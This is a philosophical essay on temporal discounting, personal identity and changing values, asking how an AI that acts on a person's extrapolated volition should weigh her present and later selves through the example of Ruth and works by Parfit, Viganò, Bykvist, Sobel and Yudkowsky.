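In 2011, Dougherty had already shown how such a person could be exploited if she also dislikes risk. Podgorski gives a version in which a patient has an even chance of a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. Before Monday, she takes a nasty-tasting pill because it brings the two outcomes closer together: it would shorten the longer operation by ten minutes and lengthen the shorter one by ten. On Tuesday, she can't remember whether she has had the operation. She takes a second pill, which would cut ten minutes from an operation on Wednesday but cause ten minutes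 of pain that day if the operation is already over. The second pill cancels the first, so whichever operation she was due to have, she is in pain for exactly as long as she would have been without the pills, and she has put up with the nasty taste for no benefit.

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan reach a similar conclusion by considering regret. In their example, Jack wins a free dinner that he can have on any night of the week. Whichever night he picks, he will wish the next morning that the dinner were still to come. If he wants to avoid regret, he must wait for the last night, even if the meal will be worse by then. Podgorski replies that if the last meal is worse, Jack will regret choosing it as soon as he has booked. It also isn't always sensible to avoid regret. Richard Pettigrew imagines a diner choosing between two set menus. On the first, she gets lemon sorbet and a pill that makes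 her love it but love chocolate ice cream even more. On the second, she gets the ice cream and a pill that makes her hate it but hate the sorbet slightly more. Only the second menu avoids regret, but it means eating something she hates.

None of these arguments is decisive, and Dougherty doesn't expect any single one to be. Someone who is sure that the patient's relief is reasonable can always reject a premise. Dougherty hopes that enough arguments together will weaken that confidence. Until they do, anyone who defends neutrality by arguing that timing is arbitrary has to say that nearly everyone is wrong to find the patient's relief reasonable.

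Extrapolated volition can treat the two biases differently without settling that argument, because people have different attitudes towards them. Many people disown their bias toward the near. They say they should save more, and more than a quarter of the Philippine clients accepted a lock on their savings even though it paid no extra interest. It is hard to imagine anyone paying to be rid of her relief that an operation was over. An AI would therefore have some grounds for thinking that Ruth would give up her present bias if she reflected on it, but almost none for thinking that she would give up the relief. Some people, though, are steadily impatient and never wish to be different. If Ruth is one of them, the AI can show her Sidgwick's argument and describe what her life at 75 will be like. If she still wants her pleasures early, taking that preference away would override her.

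## Whether weaker ties to a later self justify a smaller weight

Ruth may have a better reason than its distance in time to care less about her life at 75. By then she may have new friends and beliefs, and may have forgotten much of what matters to her at 40. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) accepts for the sake of argument that nobody should care less about a pain just because it is further in the future, but argues that a person can still rationally care less about a later self to whom she has weaker psychological ties.

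### Parfit's argument

Parfit distinguishes two relations between earlier and later selves. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a character trait. It comes in degrees because there can be many or few of these links. Continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) illustrates the difference with someone who no longer remembers a certain day. Her memory is still continuous with that day if, on every day since then, she remembered the day before.

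The argument has four steps:

1. What matters in survival is connectedness and continuity, rather than identity itself.
2. Connectedness matters as well as continuity.
3. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over long periods.
4. So a person can rationally care less about a distant part of her future, because one of her reasons for caring about it is weaker.

To support the claim about identity, Parfit imagines dividing into two people, each with his memories and character. He can't be the same person as both of them, because they are two people. But each is as closely tied to him as his self tomorrow would ordinarily be, so it would be absurd for him to regard the division as death. If that is right, identity isn't what he should care about.

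Parfit argues that more than the unbroken chain matters. Suppose that in two days you will remember only what happens tomorrow. The chain will be intact, but most people would be horrified. A person could also stop loving everyone she now loves through a series of small changes, and most people would regret that too.

The last step is the hardest to defend. Parfit once relied on the general principle that an important relation can matter less when it is weaker. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that this assumes what Parfit needs to prove, because an opponent can say that connectedness within a life is an exception. Parfit agreed, and instead pointed to other relations that plausibly matter less when they are weaker, such as friendship, kinship and complicity in a crime. He then compared a day of pain tomorrow with one in forty years, and argued that it cannot be irrational to care less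 about the later pain when one of the two reasons for caring has largely gone. That is plausible, but it comes close to restating the conclusion. Someone who thinks ordinary lives never lose enough connectedness to make a difference still has little reason to change her mind.

Even if the argument works, it only permits Ruth to discount, so she would not be irrational if she cared equally about every year. Parfit admits that his theory has to explain when such a discount is too steep, but he doesn't explain it.

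### A discount for change

Parfit's discount depends on how much a person changes, not on how long she waits. He thinks her ties to herself next month are almost as close as her ties to herself tomorrow, and her ties to herself next year may not be much weaker, but her ties to herself in forty years are far weaker. His discount therefore seldom applies to the near future, where present bias has its largest effect.

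Ruth's weak ties to herself at 75 might justify never starting the fund, but they can't justify starting it at 40 and emptying it at 41, because those ties hardly change in that year.

The weight given to a later self can also fall suddenly and rise again. Suppose Ruth joins the religious order at 70, leaves it at 78, and goes back to her old friends and ambitions. The table compares an ordinary discount of 2 per cent a year with invented figures for how connected Ruth at 40 is to each later self.

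| Age of later self | Weight at 2 per cent a year | Weight by connectedness |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 69 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 71, in the order | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 80, after leaving | 0.45 | 0.65 |

If Ruth at 40 had to choose between a painful operation at 71 and the same operation at 80, the ordinary discount would favour 80 because it is later, but the connectedness discount would favour 71, when she will be least like her 40-year-old self.

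### Replies from Brink and Korsgaard

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink defends equal concern for all parts of a life. One of his replies to Parfit is that Parfit's argument would give people less reason to improve themselves. An addict who recovers may have a different outlook and different friends afterward, so on Parfit's view he seems to have less reason to seek the benefits of recovery. Parfit has an answer to this. He imagines that hypnosis cures him of laziness, untidiness, a fear of flying and an addiction to nicotine, and removes his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to the resulting person, but he would welcome the change because he values the new features. Brink's objection does work against an AI that followed a cruder rule, multiplying every later benefit by a connectedness score and ignoring whether Ruth would welcome the change.

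Brink also argues that identity depends on continuity. If Ruth at 40 is the same person as Ruth at 60, and Ruth at 60 is the same person as Ruth at 80, then Ruth at 40 must be the same person as Ruth at 80. Connectedness doesn't always carry over in this way, since Ruth at 80 may remember being 60 but not being 40. She therefore remains the same person even as connectedness fades. Parfit can agree and still say that connectedness matters, because the person who will soon remember only one day will lose something important without losing her identity.

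Their disagreement about relatives is more useful for an AI. Parfit notes that all his relatives are equally his relatives, yet he may leave more money to his children than to his cousins. Likewise, all of Ruth's years are equally hers, but she may favour the close ones. Brink replies that a man may divide his estate this way because it is his own, but if the property belonged to the whole family, equal concern for its members would be the right rule. So it matters whether the $5,000 belongs to Ruth at 40 or to Ruth over her whole life. She earned it at 40, perhaps with skills she worked for at 20, and the law treats it as hers for life. Brink's analogy therefore fits the fund better, although it won't persuade someone who denies that the whole person is the one whose interests count.

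Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent, without disputing Parfit's account of what a person is made of. A person may have several conflicting wishes at once but has only one body, so the parts of the mind have to settle on one course of action to get anything done. Korsgaard mentions a man who, after surgeons had disconnected his brain hemispheres, once tried to hug his wife with one arm and shove her away with the other.

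The same is true over time. Careers and friendships take years, so a present self who cares about them needs later selves to cooperate. Korsgaard concludes that "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead." She doesn't think we can make clear sense of a self whose concerns are all in the present, since even a trivial action takes some time.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Ruth can treat her later selves as strangers, but it doesn't show that she must give them equal weight. A country can act as a single agent and still run up debts that its later citizens must pay, and Ruth could have a coherent plan to travel while she is young and live frugally when she is old.

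Korsgaard's account also affects how an AI should measure change. She thinks a person can change drastically and remain herself if she brings the change about, but not if outside forces impose it. Brink similarly holds that a change of career preserves connectedness when it comes from rethinking one's abilities and responsibilities. If Ruth joins the order after ten years of reading and argument, she may be closely tied to the nun she becomes. If a cult wears her down over a month, the ties are weaker, even if she ends up with the same beliefs. An AI that only counted changed beliefs would treat the two cases alike.

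### Duties to a later self

Parfit thinks that people who ruin their own old age act wrongly, even if we can no longer call all such behaviour irrational, because people should not do to their later selves what it would be wrong to do to others. Bernard Williams, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, warned readers that this makes imprudence "not irrational but immoral". Parfit compares later selves to future generations, in that they "have no vote". His example is a boy who starts smoking although he knows it may give him a painful death fifty years later. The boy cares about the man he will become roughly as much as he cares about his friends' elderly parents.

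There are two ways to defend this claim. One is that the boy increases the total amount of suffering, and that the suffering being his own is no excuse. The other is that people have special obligations to their later selves, like those they have to their children or patients. Either would strengthen the case for interfering, because although people often claim a right to be foolish with their own lives, few think they have a right to do serious wrong. Parfit concludes that others should prevent great imprudence, even by coercion, though he accepts that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to tell what is a mistake.

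An AI could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same weak ties. It will give Ruth at 75 less weight if it adopts Ruth's concerns at 40, but it has more reason to protect her if it treats her as somewhat like another person, because Ruth at 40 then has less authority to accept harm on her behalf. This duty is limited, though, because Parfit is talking about great harm, which one holiday does not usually cause.

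Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, makes the idea more definite by treating a person's present and later selves as separate agents for practical purposes, each entitled to live by her own principles. The present self has more power only because she comes first. Viganò concludes that the present self must preserve health, an adequate education, income, basic freedoms and anything else a later self would need to pursue any set of principles. The later self has a matching "right to an open present", which Viganò adapts from Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. The present self is also responsible to the later one for the predictable effects of her actions.

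Viganò's example is a young athlete who wants to turn professional. She may specialise, but should also get enough education to do something else if she later stops caring about sport. She does not have to keep every option open, because that would prevent her from living by her own principles now. If she gives up sport, she has no duty to finish what her younger self started.

For Ruth, this would mean keeping enough money for housing and medical care at 75 and spending the rest as she likes. She could give money to the order at 70 if she left enough to live on at 80. The AI would not need to predict whether she will join the order, since she will need food and medicine either way.

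One objection is that Ruth at 75 can't have rights because she doesn't exist yet. Viganò replies with the example of someone who injects a person with a virus that causes no symptoms for 15 years and then kills him. The delay doesn't make the injection any less a violation of his right to life. Another objection is that duties to oneself are empty because one can always release oneself from them. Viganò replies, following the philosopher Paul Schofield, that only the later self could release the earlier one, and she isn't there to do it.

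In Viganò's theory, a choice either protects the later self's agency or fails to, however weak the ties between the selves. Parfit, by contrast, lets protection shrink as ties weaken, and the philosopher Richard Pettigrew weighs the selves' preferences against each other. Viganò's all-or-nothing test makes the duty clearer but is hard to apply to risks. Almost anything Ruth does, including driving to work, slightly raises the chance that she will be ill or poor at 75, and the test gives no way to decide how much risk is too much. Viganò also suggests that people should act as if their later selves will exist. An AI that took this literally would keep saving for Ruth's old age even after her doctor had said she was unlikely to reach 60.

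### Whether a helper should share Ruth's partiality

Parfit's reason for discounting is that Ruth at 40 has weak ties to Ruth at 75. An AI shares no memories or ambitions with Ruth at either age, so the argument gives it no reason of its own to favour Ruth at 40. Adam Smith's impartial spectator was in the same position. Brink points out that someone who cares about another person can care equally about all parts of that person's life.

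But not every helper should be impartial. If Ruth wants to leave her house to her daughter and nothing to her cousin, her solicitor should write that into the will, even though the solicitor has no closer ties to the daughter. A doctor who treats both the daughter and the cousin, however, should not take the cousin's illness less seriously because Ruth does. An AI that acts on extrapolated volition carries out wishes, as the solicitor does, but it will also be acting for Ruth at 75. It can reasonably give the older Ruth less weight only if Ruth would want that on reflection and it is entitled to take its instructions from Ruth at 40 alone.

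### Felt continuity and patience

Whether Ruth would want it on reflection depends partly on why people discount their later years. If people actually act on the reason Parfit describes, those who expect to change more should be less patient. Shane Frederick made the first attempt to test this, in work that began with his 1999 dissertation. He asked people how connected they felt to their future selves and found no correlation between their answers and their discount rates.

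Ersner-Hershfield, Garton and colleagues (2009), in *Don't stop thinking about tomorrow*, suspected that the question was too abstract, so they used pictures. Participants chose from seven pairs of circles, which ranged from no overlap to almost complete overlap, to show how similar they felt to themselves in ten years. The researchers ran three studies:

- 65 Stanford students rated their similarity and, at least a week later, made 21 hypothetical choices between money now and more money in 10 to 75 days. Those who felt more similar to their future selves chose to wait more often (correlation 0.42).
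- 40 people made similar choices, with a chance of real payment, and the correlation was 0.30. They also judged whether 96 words such as personality traits described them now and would describe them in ten years. People who felt more similar gave more matching answers (0.34).
- 155 adults aged 20 to 86 from the San Francisco area reported their assets. Those who felt more similar had more (0.34, or 0.23 after allowing for age). There was no significant link with debt.

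A correlation of 0.34 means that felt similarity accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in assets. The similarity may not cause the difference in assets, since people who expect to be comfortable in ten years may find it more pleasant to identify with their future selves. The time scales also fit Parfit's argument poorly. Hardly anyone changes much in 75 days, so his argument would justify almost no discount over that period. How much the students said they cared about their future selves did not significantly predict their patience, which is a difficulty for a theory in which weak ties lead people to care less.

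In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, Bartels and Rips came closer to testing Parfit's claim by asking about particular intervals of time. The more connected people felt to the selves at either end of an interval, the less they discounted money and good days at work over it. When deciding for fictional characters, people preferred benefits to come before a life-changing event rather than after it.

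Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tested whether people's sense of connection to their future selves affects their patience. A week or two before graduation, 141 university students read either that graduation changes a person's core identity or that identity stays the same. The students then chose between a $120 gift card in a week and a larger one in a year, with a chance of winning what they chose. Those who had read about change wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but which passage they read accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in patience.

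People who expect to change might also refuse to wait because they don't know what they will like. Bartels and Urminsky tested this with 118 young adults. Half had to commit to one shop for their gift card, while the rest could choose the shop when the card became usable. Being able to choose later made people more willing to wait, but reading about change reduced patience by a similar amount in both groups. Uncertainty about their tastes therefore doesn't seem to explain the drop in patience.

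In another experiment, 97 students read the same passage about mixed evidence on identity. Some then judged how easily they could think of two reasons why their own identity would stay stable over the next year, and the others did the same for ten reasons, which sounds harder. The ten-reason group felt slightly less connected to the person they would be in a year (4.29 against 4.71). They valued a dollar in a year at about 48 cents, compared with 65 cents in the two-reason group. They also chose to buy a laptop 1.8 months earlier, although its price was falling from $2,000 to $1,000 over the year.

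Urminsky and Frederick (2012), in *To Know and To Care*, later found that feeling connected reduces spending only when people think about what else the money could do. A person can care a great deal about her old age and still buy the holiday because she never compares the two. (This is the same Frederick who had originally found no link with discount rates.)

These experiments can't show that anyone is right to discount. Bartels and Urminsky say they are describing how people choose, and the boy who smokes because he feels remote from his old age would fit their account. But the results weaken one possible justification. The students who thought about ten reasons became less patient than those who thought about two because of how the experimenters worded a question, not because they were going to change more during the year. Even the more patient group took 35 cents off a dollar for a year's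 delay, far more than Parfit's argument would support over so short a time. An AI applying Parfit's discount would have to estimate how much Ruth will really change, and could not infer this from her feelings or her spending.

### Discounting as costly empathy

People may also discount later years because it takes effort to imagine them. Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, cite work by Hal Hershfield and colleagues in which people saved more after seeing computer-generated images of their future selves. The images could have worked simply by making old age easier to imagine, though the result is often taken as evidence that felt connectedness matters. Seeing such an image doesn't bring Ruth's values at 75 any closer to her present ones, and might even remind her how much she will change. An increase in saving after seeing an image also wouldn't show that the effect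 lasts.

In Noor and Takeoka's model, a person chooses how much to empathise with each later self. She picks weights D(t), between 0 and 1, to maximise the sum over all later periods of

D(t)u(x_t) − φ_t(D(t)).

Here u(x_t) is the enjoyment she will get in period t, and φ_t is the mental effort it takes to give that period the weight D(t). She then values a plan by adding her present enjoyment to the weighted enjoyment of her later selves. The 2026 version adds a limit, K, on her total mental effort.

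Suppose imagining any later period takes effort of 10D², where D is the weight she gives it. If she isn't at her limit, the best weight for a benefit of u is u/20. A later benefit of 5 gets a weight of 0.25 and is worth 1.25 to her now, while a benefit of 10 gets a weight of 0.5 and is worth 5. Doubling the benefit makes it four times as valuable to her now, because a larger benefit is worth more effort to imagine. This would explain why people are usually more patient about large sums than small ones.

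The limit produces stranger behaviour. Let K be 2.5, just enough to give one later period a weight of 0.5. Ruth would rather have a benefit of 10 in her old age, worth 5 to her now, than a benefit of 4 today. Now add a benefit of 10 in middle age to both options. If she waits, she has to divide her effort between two later selves, so each gets a weight of about 0.35 and the plan is worth 7.1. If she takes the 4 today, she can give all her effort to middle age, which then gets a weight of 0.5, and the plan is worth 9. So she takes the 4, although the extra benefit is the same in both plans and Parfit's ties haven't changed.

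Noor and Takeoka show that the limit on people's capacity to empathise with their later selves could also make them more patient as they age, because they have fewer later periods to imagine. But more capacity doesn't always increase saving. In a three-period example, a person who foresees her later choices may save less when all her selves can empathise more, because her plans can become less consistent.

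Parfit's view and this model imply different answers about what Ruth would want if she knew more and thought faster. If she discounts her old age because it is hard to imagine, she would discount it less with unlimited mental capacity. But if she discounts it because she expects to change, better information could make her discount it more. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people expect to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older remember changing over the past ten. If Ruth learned how different she was likely to be at 75, she might feel less connected to her older self and want to save less for her.

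## Which versions of the person to consult when values change

Ruth at 40 may want to save less for the nun she will become because she thinks the nun's values are mistaken and doesn't want to pay for them, even if she isn't impatient. A discount rate can't capture that objection, because it would also reduce what she saves for a later self who agreed with her. Before the AI can decide how much weight to give each self, it has to know which selves to consult, and whether to consult them as they are or as they would be with better information.

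### The Russian nobleman

Parfit describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it, which he can do only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

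Most people think that whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it. They make exceptions when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he made a friend promise to withhold. But Parfit supposes that the husband is thinking clearly. A general who orders an attack at dawn, and tells his troops to ignore any later order, can still call it off. By the same reasoning, the husband can release his wife, unless she made her promise to somebody else. Parfit suggests that she may think she did. She loves the young man she married, regards her husband as his replacement, and feels bound to the young man as people feel bound to the dead.

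The young man can say that he thought hard about his ideals, foresaw what would weaken them, and acted before wealth could influence him. If he is right about the cause, his later conservatism comes from owning land, not from any argument. The older man can say that he is of sound mind, has seen more of the world, and is the one who will live without the income. He can also cite Parfit's concession that a person who makes a promise may be able to bind only his present self. If the young man could not have bound him with a promise, it isn't obvious why a signature should.

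The wording of the case also favours the young man. In Parfit's 1973 version, the wife is to regard her future husband "only as his later self". In the 1984 version, he is a "corrupted later self", which assumes that his values have changed for the worse. Most modern readers probably also want the peasants to have the land. To check whether this affects their judgement, they can imagine a young conservative who expects to become a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away. If they now see her loyalty as obstinacy, sympathy for the peasants strongly influenced their judgement of the original case.

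Real people have made similar arrangements. In *Future Self Paternalism*, Robin Hanson quotes the economist Robert Fogel, who chose to work for a left-wing youth organisation after college instead of joining his father's meat-packing business. His father pointed out that he could earn more in business and pay several activists with the difference. Fogel refused because he expected to give a little less each year until he gave nothing. The philosopher Toby Ord told Hanson that he wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charity in poor countries.

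Hanson objected that their later selves would be just as intelligent and better informed, so it was odd to expect them to be so much more biased. Ord replied that he was mainly guarding against a change in what he wanted, not in what he believed. He also didn't intend to bind himself completely. He would feel bad about breaking the pledge for a poor reason, and other people would think less of him, but he could break it if he needed a year's salary to save his life. Ord's later self can therefore overrule him by accepting that guilt and disapproval, whereas the Russian's later self needs the consent of someone who has promised to refuse.

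An AI that manages Ruth's money could be in the wife's position. Suppose Ruth at 40 tells it never to let the religious order have her savings, whatever she may say later. At 70, calm and well informed, she asks it to give the order the money. If the AI treats her earlier instruction as decisive, it treats her at 70 as if she had no authority over her own life.

### Giving priority to present values

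Parfit also argues for the earlier self without appealing to replacement. He takes an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but knows that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. The young man could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep open a path to respectability, or he could refuse to let values he despises influence him. Parfit thinks giving the two sets equal weight would be irrational, since the young man considers one justified and the other worthless.

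A person who expects to grow wiser should defer to his later values, but according to Parfit he has in effect already adopted them. If he expects his judgement to decline, he should trust his earlier values. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works. A sceptic may ask why a person should be more likely to be right today than at any other age. Parfit takes this doubt seriously, but there is equal reason to doubt that anyone is more likely to be right than other people. Someone who gives all his own past and future values equal weight for this reason should give the values of every other well-informed, rational person equal weight too.

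Ruth should act on the values she has at the time, whether she is 40 or 70, but this does not tell the AI which version of her to serve. The AI deals with her at both ages and holds neither set of values as its own. It could adopt her current values, but then it would help her at 70 to undo what it had helped her do at 40.

Giving every self an equal say also has odd results. Parfit imagines spending fifty years working and paying to save Venice, and wanting to be one of its saviours even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If the AI added up his desires by strength and duration, the old ones might outweigh the new, and he ought to keep paying even though he no longer wants to and never will again. Parfit thinks this should embarrass anyone who holds that the timing of a desire doesn't matter.

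Many desires do not raise this problem because they apply only if the person still has them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually means that she wants to swim if she still feels like it then. The AI can ask Ruth at 40 which of her wishes are like this. She may want the cottage only if she will still want it at 75, so a change of taste would create no conflict. But she may want her money kept from the order even if she comes to love it, just as the Russian wanted the land given away whatever he later thought.

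*Remaining True to Ourselves* discusses patients with severely reduced mental abilities and offers a way to decide when former values count. On its "Status Model", it is wrong to appeal to a person's former values while she can still value or care about things, because that ability gives her present outlook a special standing. Her former values can matter once she has lost the ability. Ruth can still value things at 70, so on this view the AI should let her give to the order. If she developed advanced dementia at 85, her former values could count again, but the AI would still have to choose between those she held at 40 and those she held at 80.

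### Too many voices

Perhaps the disagreement would disappear if the AI consulted better-informed versions of Ruth. Several philosophers have held that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed, perfectly rational version of her would advise her to want. They appeal to the ideal version's advice, rather than to what the ideal version wants for herself, because the two have different needs. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) point out in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* that a woman who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed counterpart already knows the time and doesn't want to look it up.

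Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. One of his objections, which Muehlhauser and Williamson call "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes over time and her ideal version's outlook changes with it. Ruth therefore has one ideal advisor at 40, another at 41 and another at 70. All of them know every relevant fact and reason perfectly, but the advisor based on Ruth at 40 may care most about her independence and the one based on Ruth at 70 about obedience and prayer, so they may give her opposite advice about the money.

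The AI could consult only one version of Ruth, but any choice of age seems arbitrary. If it consults her present self, the answer may change every year and will depend heavily on when somebody switches the AI on. Consulting her at the end of her life, say at 90, has some appeal because she will have seen the whole of it, but by then she will hardly have to live with the results. If the AI picks the age at which her values are best, it needs a standard for good values that doesn't come from any version of her.

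Or it could combine the advice. In that case it needs to know how to trade one advisor's strong objection against another's mild approval. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to the old difficulty of comparing the well-being of different people. A preference that scores 8 on one advisor's scale may be weaker than one that scores 6 on another's, and nothing in Ruth's behaviour at either age fixes the exchange rate. (How to set such weights is a question of its own.)

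The advisors would sometimes agree. If Ruth joins the order because she believes its founder worked miracles, and he was a fraud, both advisors would know that. But if she joins because she loves silence and a shared routine, there may be no false belief to correct. Muehlhauser and Williamson describe agreement as a substantive claim that needs defending, and they think it unlikely. Sobel gives a reason for doubt. He holds that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make her unable to experience another without bias. An advisor who has been a nun for twenty years may no longer be able to appreciate the life of a woman who never wanted to be one.

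To avoid this problem, an advisor might live each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life in this way may be very unlike living it, and that the process might drive the advisor mad. She might also find Ruth's ordinary life so limited that she thought Ruth better off dead. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as attributing human weaknesses to an idealised system. He also thinks Sobel demands too much, because an ethical system that is allowed occasional errors does not need an advisor who has lived every life.

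A commenter on Gwern's essay suggests that if some advisors recommend one life and others another, neither life is better. Similarly, a good definition of baldness should leave borderline cases undecided. The suggestion seems reasonable as an account of what is good for Ruth, and it would stop the AI from claiming that either entering the convent or refusing to is a mistake. But the AI would still have to do something with her money, and could only say that either choice was permissible.

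Allowing for error helps less with disagreement among ideal selves than with madness. Another commenter quotes the philosopher David Enoch, who compares an ideal advisor to a watch. We check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, every reading would be correct. Similarly, an imperfect estimate of Ruth's good can be close to the truth only if there is a truth about her good. If her good is whatever her ideal self would want, and she has thirty ideal selves who disagree, more accurate simulations won't show the AI which of them is right.

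### Choices that change the chooser

So far Ruth's later values have been the same whatever the AI does, but a person's later values often depend on the choice itself. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses decisions such as having a first child, which may teach a person something she could not have known before and also change what she cares about. Paul imagines an offer to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted recommends it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. The AI can tell Ruth that most women who enter the order are content, as it could tell her how dialysis patients rate their lives. That helps predict how she would feel afterwards, but it doesn't settle whether she should want to become someone who feels that way. Paul suggests that people can instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life and the new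 preferences would be like.

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, notes that a person's idea of the good at one time may conflict radically with her idea of it at another, so it is unclear which one a prudent life should serve. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives the problem a particularly awkward form. Suppose that if Ruth marries she will prefer to be single, and if she stays single she will prefer to be married. She can't solve this by deferring to her later self, because her decision determines which later self there will be. Some invented ratings out of ten show the pattern:

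| | Her rating of married life | Her rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 6 | 8 |
| If she stays single | 9 | 4 |

Whether Ruth marries or stays single, she will wish she had chosen the other life. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist explains that her preferences can't settle the choice because she would first need to know which preference should decide it. In the 2006 article, he solves this by counting only how a person feels about a life while she is leading it. Married Ruth rates married life 6 and single Ruth rates single life 4, so she should marry. The ratings of 8 and 9 don't count because each is for a life she isn't leading when she rates it.

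The solution depends on the 6 and the 4 being on the same scale, so it still faces the difficulty of comparing selves. It also gives the young Russian's ideals no special authority. If he would be contented as a landlord and miserable without his estates, it is prudent for him to keep the land, although he may have moral reasons to give it away. The rule also favours any change that makes a person easier to please, which is dangerous when an AI can influence the change.

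### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humanity as a whole, but Muehlhauser and Williamson point out that it probably also requires an answer for each individual, which they call Personal CEV. They think "too many voices" is as serious a problem for Personal CEV as for ideal advisors. Yudkowsky's paper describes three ways in which an extrapolation can be a poor guide, and gives the AI less licence to act as these problems get worse, but it has no procedure for choosing among the versions of Ruth at different ages.

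Spread, or unpredictability, can grow from a single uncertainty. Ruth's uncertainty about what kind of person to be can affect hundreds of her other decisions. If the AI can't predict whether she will enter the order, it can't predict where she will live or whom she will want to support. The marriage case is close to what Yudkowsky calls muddle, or self-contradiction, since Ruth will be dissatisfied either way. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her now.

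He then proposes that distance, muddle and spread should weaken the case for telling people to do something much faster than the case for telling them not to. His example is a distant future in which people have an 80 per cent chance of placing a huge value on cheesecake, for no reason anyone today could understand. This would be a poor argument for encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but a good one for stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. In Ruth's case, the preferences of a remote and barely comprehensible later self could justify stopping her from burning her family letters, but not sending her to a convent.

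The reason is that a warning usually leaves more options open than a direction does. If Ruth has ten ways to use her money and a later self rules out one, she still has nine, but if that self chooses for her, only one is left. Yudkowsky makes the required level of agreement depend on how narrow a range of futures the AI would exclude or aim for. But when there are only two options, warning against one amounts to directing the person to the other. The Russian can keep his estates or give them away, so a warning against either is an instruction to do the other. The rule works best when the person can delay the decision, because they can then respond to a warning by waiting.

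Yudkowsky wants regret to act as an escape hatch: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". This is a sensible safeguard against a mistake that everyone would come to regret, but in the Russian's case, one of his selves would object to either outcome. The older man will be horrified if the document stands, and if his wife revokes it, she betrays the young man, who was horrified at the thought of changing his mind.

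He is also wary of preventing a future just because it horrifies people now. An American in 1800 who saw the country in 2000 would have detested much of it, and he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. So Ruth's disgust at 40 is weak evidence that the nun has been corrupted. In everyday life, though, he thinks a friend should extrapolate only as far as Ruth would readily agree, and should accept her answer if she has heard the argument and still disagrees. People are too bad at extrapolation, and too fond of running other people's lives, to be trusted to go further.

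Yudkowsky demotes the rule about warnings later in the same paper, so it should not be presented as a fixed part of CEV. He had confused a procedure for finding out what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and the rule belonged to the description. Building it into the starting procedure might make a bad design too hard to replace, since large changes would need nearly everyone to agree. He therefore reclassified the rules about influence as optional additions, which might appear in the starting procedure only if they did not create this problem. The line about screaming comes after the demotion and has no such qualification, so a designer could keep the escape hatch without the exact asymmetry.

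### A parliament of one person's selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a way to hear from many versions of Ruth without choosing one. The AI simulates her developing along different paths from various starting ages. It appoints some of these versions to a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a parliament for people unsure which moral theory is true.

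Trading matters because the delegates care about different things. The nun may give up her claim on the house if the others let her leave something to the order, while a delegate who loves travel may care only about the years before 60. No delegate has to live every life and forget it, so Sobel's worries about amnesia don't arise. His worry that an advisor might think Ruth better off dead remains, as Muehlhauser and Williamson admit. Each delegate may also misjudge the lives it hasn't lived. Muehlhauser and Williamson say only that they would know more about their own values if they learned what their parliaments had decided, not that the parliament defines what is good for a person.

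They leave open who should sit in the parliament. If most of the lives Ruth could lead would drive her insane, choosing delegates at random might produce what they call "a vote by the mad". Even without insanity, the method of selection can decide the result. Suppose Ruth has two possible lives between 40 and 90, and joins the order at 70 in one of them. If the AI takes one delegate for each year of that life, the nuns have 21 seats out of 51, or 41 per cent. If it does the same for both lives, they have 21 out of 102, or 21 per cent. If it takes one delegate from each life at age 75, they have half. The values Ruth holds at each age in each life are the same in all three cases. To defend one of these parliaments, a designer would need a view about how ages and possible lives should be represented, which is much of what the parliament was meant to settle.

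The starting point for bargaining can matter even more. In a note that he added to Arbital's account of CEV in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg to Bostrom's original scheme, in which a randomly chosen delegate gets to decide everything if there is no deal. Suppose that one delegate in 100 sincerely wants the others to suffer, and that she can make things 100 units worse for them, while the best they can hope for is 1 unit. Without a deal, they expect at most

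0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The other delegates would do better with nothing, so the hostile delegate can demand all the resources in return for leaving them alone. Cederborg's objection concerns a parliament for many people, but a simulated Ruth who had come to loathe her former life could make the same threat. Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

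### Whether extrapolation replaces a person's values

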